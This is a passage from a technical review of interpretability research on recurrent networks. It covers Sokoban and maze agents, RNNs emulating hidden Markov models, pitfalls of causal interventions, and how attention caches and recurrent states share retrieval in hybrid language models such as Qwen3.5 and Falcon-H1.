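The bottom two rows are the important comparison because they hold the number of channels equal. Removing 59 channels could do more damage than removing 37, whatever they contained. Removing the memory of path channels did about four times as much harm as removing the memory of the same number of other channels. The 10.5 per cent fall shows that the other channels' memory also has some use.

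They also edited the channels directly, on 10,000 moves, and counted how often they could make the agent take some alternative action:

| Edited activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output layers | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe (2024 study) | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024 study) | 20.7% |

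The channels in the top row hold the decision just before it leaves the network, so changing them is almost the same as changing the output. Their high success rate shows that information about the decision passes through them, but not that the network computes the decision there.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for agent movement support this. For box movement, the advantage of direct editing is within the margins of error, so the older probe evidently captured much of what the agent uses.

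Experiments that changed the network's weights give further support. When two routes are equally good, connections between the short-term channels let the slightly stronger plan suppress the weaker one. After Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both plans stayed active. They also identified the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next and multiplied them by 1.4. With this change, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. Predicting the effect of a new change is stronger evidence for an account than fitting it to existing recordings. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks trained from different random starts.

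### Transplanting a memory

The Sokoban agent can see the whole board, so its memory mainly saves it from planning again. In the maze task of Li and colleagues, the agent sees only the nine squares around it. It plays many episodes in the same maze and returns to the start after each one, but keeps its hidden state. At first it has to explore. Later it settles into one route, and its hidden state moves around a closed loop as the agent repeats it.

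Li and colleagues tested whether the state on this loop contains what the agent has learned. A GRU agent with an empty memory typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they started it with the hidden state from an agent that had already settled, it typically needed about 50.

They then looked for the part of the state responsible. Canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method, finds directions in the hidden state that vary most closely with directions in another set of data, in this case descriptions of the agent's routes. Li and colleagues converted the transplanted state into these directions, replaced some of the values with random noise, and converted it back before giving it to the agent:

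| Starting state | Typical steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 |
| Full transplanted state | about 50 |
| Route-related directions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 |
| Route-related directions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 |

The third row shows that the route-related directions are enough to give the whole benefit, and the fourth shows that the rest of the state can't provide it without them. The third row also shows that not all random noise disrupts the agent, since randomising most of the state did no visible harm.

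The correlations alone would have been weaker evidence. As a control, Li and colleagues constructed random states that produced the same actions as the trained agent. These states also correlated with the routes in about three directions, while the trained agent's states had correlations above 0.7 in at least ten. Some correlation between state and behaviour is therefore expected simply because the state produces the actions.

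The transplant explains why the agent settles quickly but does not explain any one turn in the maze. Li and colleagues ran it only on the GRU maze agent, although they found closed loops and similar correlations in other architectures and games.

### Units that trigger a switch

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, traced a decision to a few units. They trained simple recurrent networks, with only random noise as input, to imitate the output of hidden Markov models. In the simplest case, the Markov model had two unobserved states and the network had 150 hidden units.

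Without input, the network always settled at a single point, although one might expect it to have two fixed points, one for each state. Noise pushed it away from that point and onto a closed orbit with two slow regions, each favouring a different output. The network lingered in one region, then moved quickly to the other. Fixed points were very informative for the review sentiment classifiers, but here they would not have shown how the network represents its two states.

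Two groups of three units, one for each direction of switching, became active just as the network began to switch. Torre and colleagues call these units kick neurons. Larger groups of units accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons. To test this account, they ran the network repeatedly from the same starting state with the same noise. When they silenced the kick neurons, the network stayed trapped in its current region. When they doubled the neurons' activity, the network overshot the other region. Interfering with the noise input to the accumulating units had the same effects, while a control intervention on other units left switching intact.

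Because the starting state and the noise were identical, only the intervention could have caused the difference between runs. This is about as well controlled as such a test can be, but most agents are harder to study than this small network, whose outputs do not affect its inputs.

### Unnatural states

An edit can put the network into a state that it would never reach on its own, just as SHAP and LIME can feed a model impossible sequences. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this is common in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states for some fact fill a disc of radius 1, with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ on its edge. Combining the first number of $(1, 0)$ with the second number of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce some states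 outside the natural range, unless that range is a box lined up with the axes. In practice, they found unnatural states with all three popular editing methods they examined.

Such states can make a wrong explanation look right. Suppose two hidden units both go from 0 to 1 when an alarm sounds, and the readout is

$$y = h_2 + \max(0,\ h_1 - 1).$$

In normal use $h_1$ never exceeds 1, so the last term is always 0 and the output depends only on $h_2$. A probe would still find the alarm in $h_1$. If no alarm has sounded and a researcher sets $h_1$ to 1, the output stays at 0. But if the researcher sets $h_1$ to 2 to get a stronger effect, the output becomes 1, and the edit seems to confirm that the network reads the alarm from $h_1$. Grant and colleagues describe this kind of case as activating a hidden pathway. They mention published experiments that multiplied activations by as much as 15.

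One reply to the objection that edits can produce unnatural hidden states is that such states aren't always a problem. The unnatural part of an edit can't change the result if it has no effect on the later layers. In a recurrent network, it must have no effect on either the readout or the next update, since a change that doesn't affect the readout now may affect a later decision. Whether an edit is harmful also depends on the claim it is meant to support. An edit that works through a hidden pathway can still show how to steer a model, even though it misrepresents how the model normally works.

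Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem by penalizing unnatural states when training the method that chooses the edits. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the edited states became more natural and the edits worked as well as before. The researchers present this as a first step, not a full solution.

This objection applies to some of the studies above more than others. The smallest edit that brings a probe's score to a threshold can still be large if the threshold is high, and the formula doesn't ensure that the resulting state is natural. The test that removed a channel's memory is safer, because the network immediately recomputed the channel from a real board. Transplanting a complete state from another run is safer still if it comes from the same maze, but Li and colleagues' randomised versions may well be unnatural. Their results are reassuring mainly because the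 agent still performed well with most of its state randomised.

### Compensation by other units

If removing part of the state changes nothing, another part may have compensated for it. In an alarm model with two copies of the latch and a readout that takes their maximum, setting either copy alone to 0 has no effect, although together they determine the answer. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit plays no role. Grant and colleagues point to several studies that found redundant circuits, or combined effects too numerous to check one by one.

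Compensation can also happen over time. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state of a settled agent, it soon returned to its usual loop. Someone who measured only the later behaviour could have concluded that the disturbed state didn't matter.

The usual remedy is to intervene on whole groups and measure the effect at once. For example, removing the memory of 37 of the 59 path channels, chosen at random, caused over two-thirds as much damage as removing the memory of all 59. If the channels had been full backups for one another, the damage should have been much smaller. Another remedy is to randomise everything except the suspected part, as in the maze experiment, since other units can't compensate if their information is gone.

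This objection mostly concerns negative results. When an edit does change the decision as predicted, the true influence may be even larger, since compensation could have masked part of it.

### Actions that change later inputs

Once an edit to the hidden state changes an agent's action, the agent receives different observations, which further change its hidden state and later actions. By the end of an episode, much of the difference may come from these new observations instead of the original edit. The fall in the Sokoban solve rate, for example, combines the direct damage to the agent's memory with the effects of every bad push that followed.

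One answer is to look only at the next action, before the inputs can differ, as the probe experiments do. Another is to replay the same inputs after the edit, as Torre and colleagues did with their noise. For an agent, though, replayed observations may no longer match its actions. If it turns left after the edit, a recording of what it saw after turning right is another kind of unnatural input.

Li and colleagues started a maze agent from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same repeating sequence of observations each time. Many of these states settled into closed loops, but only some of the loops produced the actions that would have led to those observations. The other loops could occur only when the observations were replayed.

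To explain a single decision, it makes sense to keep the inputs fixed up to that decision. But a test of whether a memory matters for reaching a goal has to let the agent's actions affect its later inputs, so the result describes the agent and its environment together.

### Mappings that can fit any account

The broadest objection concerns how researchers match a network to a proposed explanation. They may suspect that the network follows an algorithm with intermediate variables such as "an alarm has sounded". To test this, they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the hidden state so that one part represents the variable. They then run the network on two inputs, copy that part from one run into the other, reverse the map and let the network finish. The test counts as a success if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

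In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task then fits every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each input leaves a different hidden state, that some hidden state leads to each possible output, that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps.

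If every input produces a different hidden state, a flexible enough map can succeed regardless of how the network solves the task. It can identify the input from the state, look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and put that value in the chosen part. After the swap, it can select any hidden state that makes the network give the required output.

A memory that forgets can limit what a map recovers from it. The latch ends in state 1 after seven of the eight possible sequences of alarms, so no map can recover from that state which alarm sounded. The buffer keeps the whole sequence, so a flexible map can recover every alarm. A large hidden state with real-valued units may be closer to the buffer, because even faint traces of an input can be enough to identify it.

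Sutter and colleagues show that the problem also arises in practice. In one of their tasks, a model must complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. Using non-linear maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights. They also matched it, though less accurately, to small trained models that couldn't do the task. The same kind of map could be trained on a recurrent hidden state, although the models they tested were not recurrent.

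One reply is to require the map to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on names that had not appeared in training. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise. In other tests on unseen data, maps often did well if the new examples resembled the training examples, so the new cases have to differ from those in training in ways that matter.

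Another reply is to allow only linear maps. As a language model learned the task, the success of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that linear maps are more informative about the model, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes also scored higher than the model, so even they may partly learn the task. A linear map may also miss information that a network stores non-linearly, as earlier work cited by Sutter and colleagues found some recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how much flexibility to allow.

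The Sokoban results are fairly safe from this objection. The probes are linear, and the path channels need no trained map because each is a labeled set of numbers in the hidden state. A researcher who gives the "up" channel a high value and sees the agent push the box up can do little to adjust the explanation to fit the result. Studies that need a more flexible map should at least repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network. If the explanation fits that network equally well, the fit is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

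## Recurrent memory in hybrid language models

The recurrent networks in these tests are small, but some of the largest open-weight language models now also have a recurrent state. Kimi (2026) built its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model on a recurrent mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. According to Raschka, K3's weights were released on 27 July 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The Qwen3.5 models have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and the Falcon-H1 models run attention and Mamba in parallel.

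Hybrid language models have two kinds of memory, which *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes for Qwen3.5. An attention layer keeps a separate record of each past token in a cache that grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size matrix and a short window of recent inputs. If an answer depends on an early sentence in the prompt, the information could have come through either memory, and SHAP or LIME scores for the words can't show which.

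### A matrix that stores pairs

The simplest recurrent layer of this kind uses linear attention. From each token it computes three vectors: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. It adds the product of value and key to the state $S_t$, and reads the state with the query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t .$$

The product $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix that contains every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. Suppose the first token has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value $(1, 2)$, and the second has the key $(0.8, -0.6)$ and the value $(3, 1)$. The state is then

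$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8\\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8\\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1\\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A query equal to the first key returns $(1, 2)$, and a query equal to the second returns $(3, 1)$. Both values are recovered exactly, although each token's memory trace is a matrix spread over all four entries and the two traces are added together. Setting the top-right entry to 0 would change both results, to $(1.8, 2)$ and $(2.4, 1)$. A heat map of the entries, or a Shapley value for each entry, would therefore not separate the tokens.

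The two pairs don't interfere because their keys are perpendicular, and two dimensions have no room for a third perpendicular key. As Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, explain, collisions become inevitable once the text has more tokens than the key has dimensions. Their Gated DeltaNet layer, which Qwen3.5 uses, reduces the damage by first checking what the state already returns for the new key. In the form given by *SPARE* (2026), the update is

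$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t\big)k_t^\top .$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes. The bracket is the difference between the new value and the stored one, so the layer writes only a correction. Here is what happens when a third token arrives with the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(1, 1)$, with both gates at 1:

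| State | Read with first key | Read with second key | Read with third key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs stored | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Third pair added, linear attention | (1.6, 2.6) | (3.8, 1.8) | (4, 3) |
| Third pair added, Gated DeltaNet | (−0.2, 1.4) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1, 1) |

Gated DeltaNet returns the newest value exactly but distorts the older ones. Querying with the first key now returns 0.64 times the first value, minus 0.48 times the second, plus 0.6 times the third. This division among tokens is exact as long as the keys, queries and gates stay fixed, as with Mamba's hidden attention.

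Real states are larger, but they also fill up. Each recurrent layer in the smallest Qwen3.5 model has several heads, which are units that work in parallel. Each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, with room for 128 perpendicular keys. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters found a number hidden in a text of about 2,000 tokens 99.8 per cent of the time, but only 29.6 per cent of the time when the text had about 8,000 tokens. A recurrent state can thus store facts that a model can look up, but a hybrid model may not use its state this way, since it also has attention.

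### Keeping one memory and resetting the other

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested the two memories separately in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (September 2026). They ran a model on a context and saved its attention cache and recurrent state. They then restored one, reset the other, and had the model process a question normally.

The experiments used four tasks: looking up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, naming the item at a given position in a list, answering in a language requested in the context, and keeping up a persona such as a pirate. Another language model judged the personas.

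| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | State only | Cache only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | State only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary value | 100% | 0% | 89% | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| List item | 100% | 0% | 98% | 96% | 0% | 83% |
| Requested language | 97% | 70% | 1% | 94% | 79% | 1% |
| Persona | 69% | 49% | 14% | 71% | 28% | 6% |

The hybrid models in the study needed the cache for exact retrieval and almost always needed the recurrent state to preserve the language of the answer. Retrieval from the state alone never exceeded 2 per cent in any of the nine models. The state's advantage was less consistent across models. In Falcon-H1-34B, the state alone preserved the language in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the cache alone, and the cache preserved the persona better than the state did.

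Resetting one memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, so part of the collapse could be damage from the edit. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. The two contexts had different dictionaries and instructions to answer in different languages. In both smaller Qwen3.5 models, every answer gave the value from the cache's context in the language of the state's context. In Falcon-H1-34B, the value always followed the cache, but the language followed the state in only about 72 per cent of cases. This is better evidence than the resets because both memories came from complete, well-formed contexts.

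A further test shows that a model can hold information without using it. After a context that said to answer only in French, models with only the cache could often name the language but still answered in English. Qwen3.5-9B gave the English name of the requested language in 90 per cent of such tests. The instruction was available in the cache, as an alarm is available to a probe when nobody asks about it.

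The recurrent state kept some information about which words had appeared. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" had been on the list. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes to 87 per cent of related words and 10 per cent of unrelated ones. It also accepted 98 per cent of the words that had been on the list. With only the cache, it made no false identifications. The state seems to have recorded the subject of the list better than its exact words. Qwen3.5-27B showed no such difference between the two memories, wrongly accepting 29 per cent of related words with either one alone.

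Anyone who repeats the experiment also has to check that the restored state reaches the model. Much public software silently ignores a restored recurrent state when the question is fed in as several tokens at once. The model then behaves as if it had no context, so the result looks the same as if the state contained nothing. Afendulev and colleagues found this fault in one of their runs by comparing the output scores with and without the restored state. The scores were identical until they fed in the question one token at a time.

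### Carrying a name to the attention layer

Earlier work had also attributed retrieval to attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in three hybrid models, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted an attention-only model into a hybrid, keeping only 2 per cent of its attention heads. The hybrid recovered over 95 per cent of the original's performance on retrieval tasks, and its recurrent state could then shrink to an eighth of its size with limited loss. Neither result explains what the recurrent layers do during retrieval.

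Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied this with questions that need two lookups. For example, the model reads that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and is asked where the ball is. It first has to find the name "Alice", then use it to find the garden.

They took the model's internal representation of the last token in one story and put it into a second story, where Alice was somewhere else. If the representation already contained the answer, the model should give the place from the first story. If it contained only the name, the model should look up where Alice is in the second. In all twelve models they tested, the name's effect was strongest just before a layer with attention and fell across that layer, while the answer's effect rose. In Nemotron-H, which has only four attention layers, those layers accounted for 95 per cent of the rise.

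Recurrent layers helped carry the name forward for attention to use, a process Kale and colleagues call a handoff. When they replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs for "Bob", part of the lookup moved to Bob's location in all four hybrids they tested this way.

They then replaced the stored memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which can't pass anything to attention. The new memory came from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations, and a control run used a memory from the same story without the swap. In Nemotron-H, the swap multiplied the odds of Bob's old location, relative to Alice's, by 2.7. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, down to a factor of 1.3, and three showed none. Swapping two locations irrelevant to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06, so the layers were reading the stored fact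 that the question needed.

This read rarely decides the answer. If the garden is 20 times as likely as the kitchen, a 2.7-fold shift toward the kitchen still leaves the garden about 7 times as likely. Kale and colleagues also tested the exchange with the last attention layer's contribution at the final token left out. This raised the share of stories in which the exchange made the stored place the top answer by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in the weakest of the four models.

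### Building the query

In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (November 2026), Zeng, Feng and Chen found that recurrent layers can determine what attention looks up. In their prompts, they listed eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19 is the first attention layer to retrieve the value, and the three layers just before it are recurrent.

Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. Just before the last token, they copied the recurrent states of those three layers from the first run into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99 per cent of cases, although the second prompt's words had not changed. Copying the states of two earlier groups of recurrent layers had no effect, and neither did copying the three layers' input at the last token. The three layers'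 states must therefore have stored which key the question was about.

Zeng and colleagues tested how the three recurrent layers influence attention by recomputing its queries and its keys as if those layers were missing. Attention picked the right dictionary entry in only about half of the prompts with the altered queries, but in all of them with the altered keys. The recurrent layers therefore mainly supply the query that attention uses to find the value.

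These results cover short memories. The prompt ends with the start of an answer that repeats the key, so the state may have to hold the key for only a few tokens. The separate role of the first recurrent layers also has little to do with memory. Removing them destroyed retrieval, but replacing them with a fixed linear formula applied to each token separately did not reduce retrieval accuracy.

Removing the three layers would have been a poor way to discover their role, because the model still answered every question correctly without them. The share of layer 19's attention on the correct entry fell from 83 to 6 per cent, but later attention layers compensated. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the corresponding layers cut accuracy to 13 per cent, so not every model has this backup. In Qwen3.5-27B, several groups of recurrent layers guide different attention layers, and only copying the groups together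 redirects the answer.

### Storing facts or directing their retrieval

The three studies agree that attention does most of the exact retrieval. Zeng and colleagues' finding that recurrent layers build the query is compatible with the high retrieval scores that Afendulev and colleagues found with the cache alone. Resetting the recurrent state removed only what it held from the context. The model then processed the question normally, so its recurrent layers could build a new query from the question's words. Retrieval can therefore depend on recurrent computation without depending on a recurrent record of the dictionary.

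Studies disagree about whether the state also stores facts that the model can look up. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state does not work as an addressable memory, while Kale and colleagues found such lookups in four of seven hybrids. The two studies used different models and measures. None of the seven hybrids is a Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1 model. Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers, so a state that made the right answer 2.7 times as likely, but still not the most likely, would have scored zero. With an empty cache, attention also could not do the earlier steps that the later recurrent layers may rely on.

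The type of fact may matter too. Nemotron-H's later recurrent layers read information about places but showed no such effect for room numbers. Architecture alone can't explain the difference between models, because Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had the effect and the larger model NVIDIA derived it from did not. On this evidence, the recurrent state often directs retrieval, and in some hybrids it also stores facts that have a modest effect on the answer, so it is too strong to claim that hybrids in general keep their facts only in attention.

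### Factual recall in Mamba

A model without attention can carry information from earlier tokens only through its recurrent layers and their short convolutions. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) studied how Mamba-2.8b completes prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played". The fact comes from the model's trained weights, but information about Jordan has to reach the last word of the prompt.

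They replaced the name with "Pelé", which changed the answer to soccer, and then restored single internal activations from the original run. If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in the original run, $p^*$ its probability after the change of name and $p^*_{\text{restored}}$ its probability after the restoration, the effect of the activation is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{restored}} - p^*}{p - p^*}.$$

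A value of 1 means that restoring the activation fully recovered the answer. Averaged over 400 facts, the effect was large at the last word of the name in early-to-middle layers and at the last word of the prompt in late layers, as in attention-only models. The output of the state-space part had a strong effect only at the later site. This is consistent with the model first gathering stored information about the person and its recurrent memory then carrying that information to the end of the sentence. Unlike in attention-only models, no component had a strong effect at the earlier site alone.

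Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, tested the transfer more directly. They zeroed the weights linking one token to another in Mamba's hidden attention, across nine layers at a time. In both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, cutting the links from the subject's tokens to the last token in late-middle layers sharply reduced the probability of the correct answer. Cutting these links only in the one-third of features whose memory fades slowest had much the same effect as cutting them in all features, while cutting them in the fastest-fading third had little effect. One would expect this result if the recurrent memory carries the information.

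When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, even for facts the model had predicted with low confidence. This result still lacks an explanation.

Other tools made for attention-only models also work on recurrent ones. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took the state of RWKV-v5, a recurrent language model, after "Use French" and subtracted its state after "Write in English". They then asked the model for a story about dogs and added half of this difference to its state, and it wrote the story in French. This single example agrees with the later finding that the recurrent state controls the language of a hybrid's answers. The results were weaker in their tests on broader behaviour, where adding a similar difference to Mamba's activations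 changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, and sometimes hardly at all.

### From a whole channel to one trace

Swapping the entire recurrent state can show that the state determined the language of an answer, but not which layer or part of the matrix was responsible. Exchanging Alice's and Bob's places is more specific, because the two memories differ only in who is where. Even so, Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of several layers at once and reported averages over 200 stories.

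*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) comes closest to testing a single trace. In a recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a token's write is a product of a value and a key. Young trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds data from a few learned patterns, to find patterns of the same form. At 92.4 per cent of the 4,851 token positions tested, replacing the token's write with the best-matching pattern changed the model's predictions less than deleting it did.

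Young also derived a formula for how much such a pattern, written at step $s$, changes the score of a possible next token at step $t$:

$$\Delta \text{score} \approx \Big(\prod_{j=s+1}^{t} \alpha_j\Big)\,(k^\top q_t)\,(v^\top u).$$

The product is the fraction of the pattern that survives the gates, $k^\top q_t$ measures how well the pattern's key matches the current query, and $v^\top u$ measures how much its value favours the token with readout weights $u$. The whole expression is close to the credit a user would want for one trace. For eight patterns in one head, it matched the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98.

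The formula leaves out erasure by later keys. In the earlier example, it would count the first value in full when the query matches the first key, although the third token's write has reduced that value to 0.64. Young expects the formula to work when later keys hardly overlap with the pattern's key. It failed in a head of Qwen3.5-4B and in Mamba-2, with an $R^2$ slightly below zero in both. In the same Qwen head, replacing a write was no better than deleting it. When Young used the formula to choose new writes in the small model, it predicted the direction of the change in 84.6 per cent of trials, but the correlation between predicted and actual sizes was only 0.16.

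Testing one write in one head can also miss a token that mattered, because each token writes to every recurrent layer, and Qwen3.5-9B has 24 of them. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on that model, copying the output of any one layer in the group of three before layer 19 never redirected the answer, while copying all three outputs did so in 99 per cent of cases. To credit an answer to a token's trace, researchers would therefore have to change the token's writes in several layers together, keep the rest of each state, and check the effect on that particular answer.
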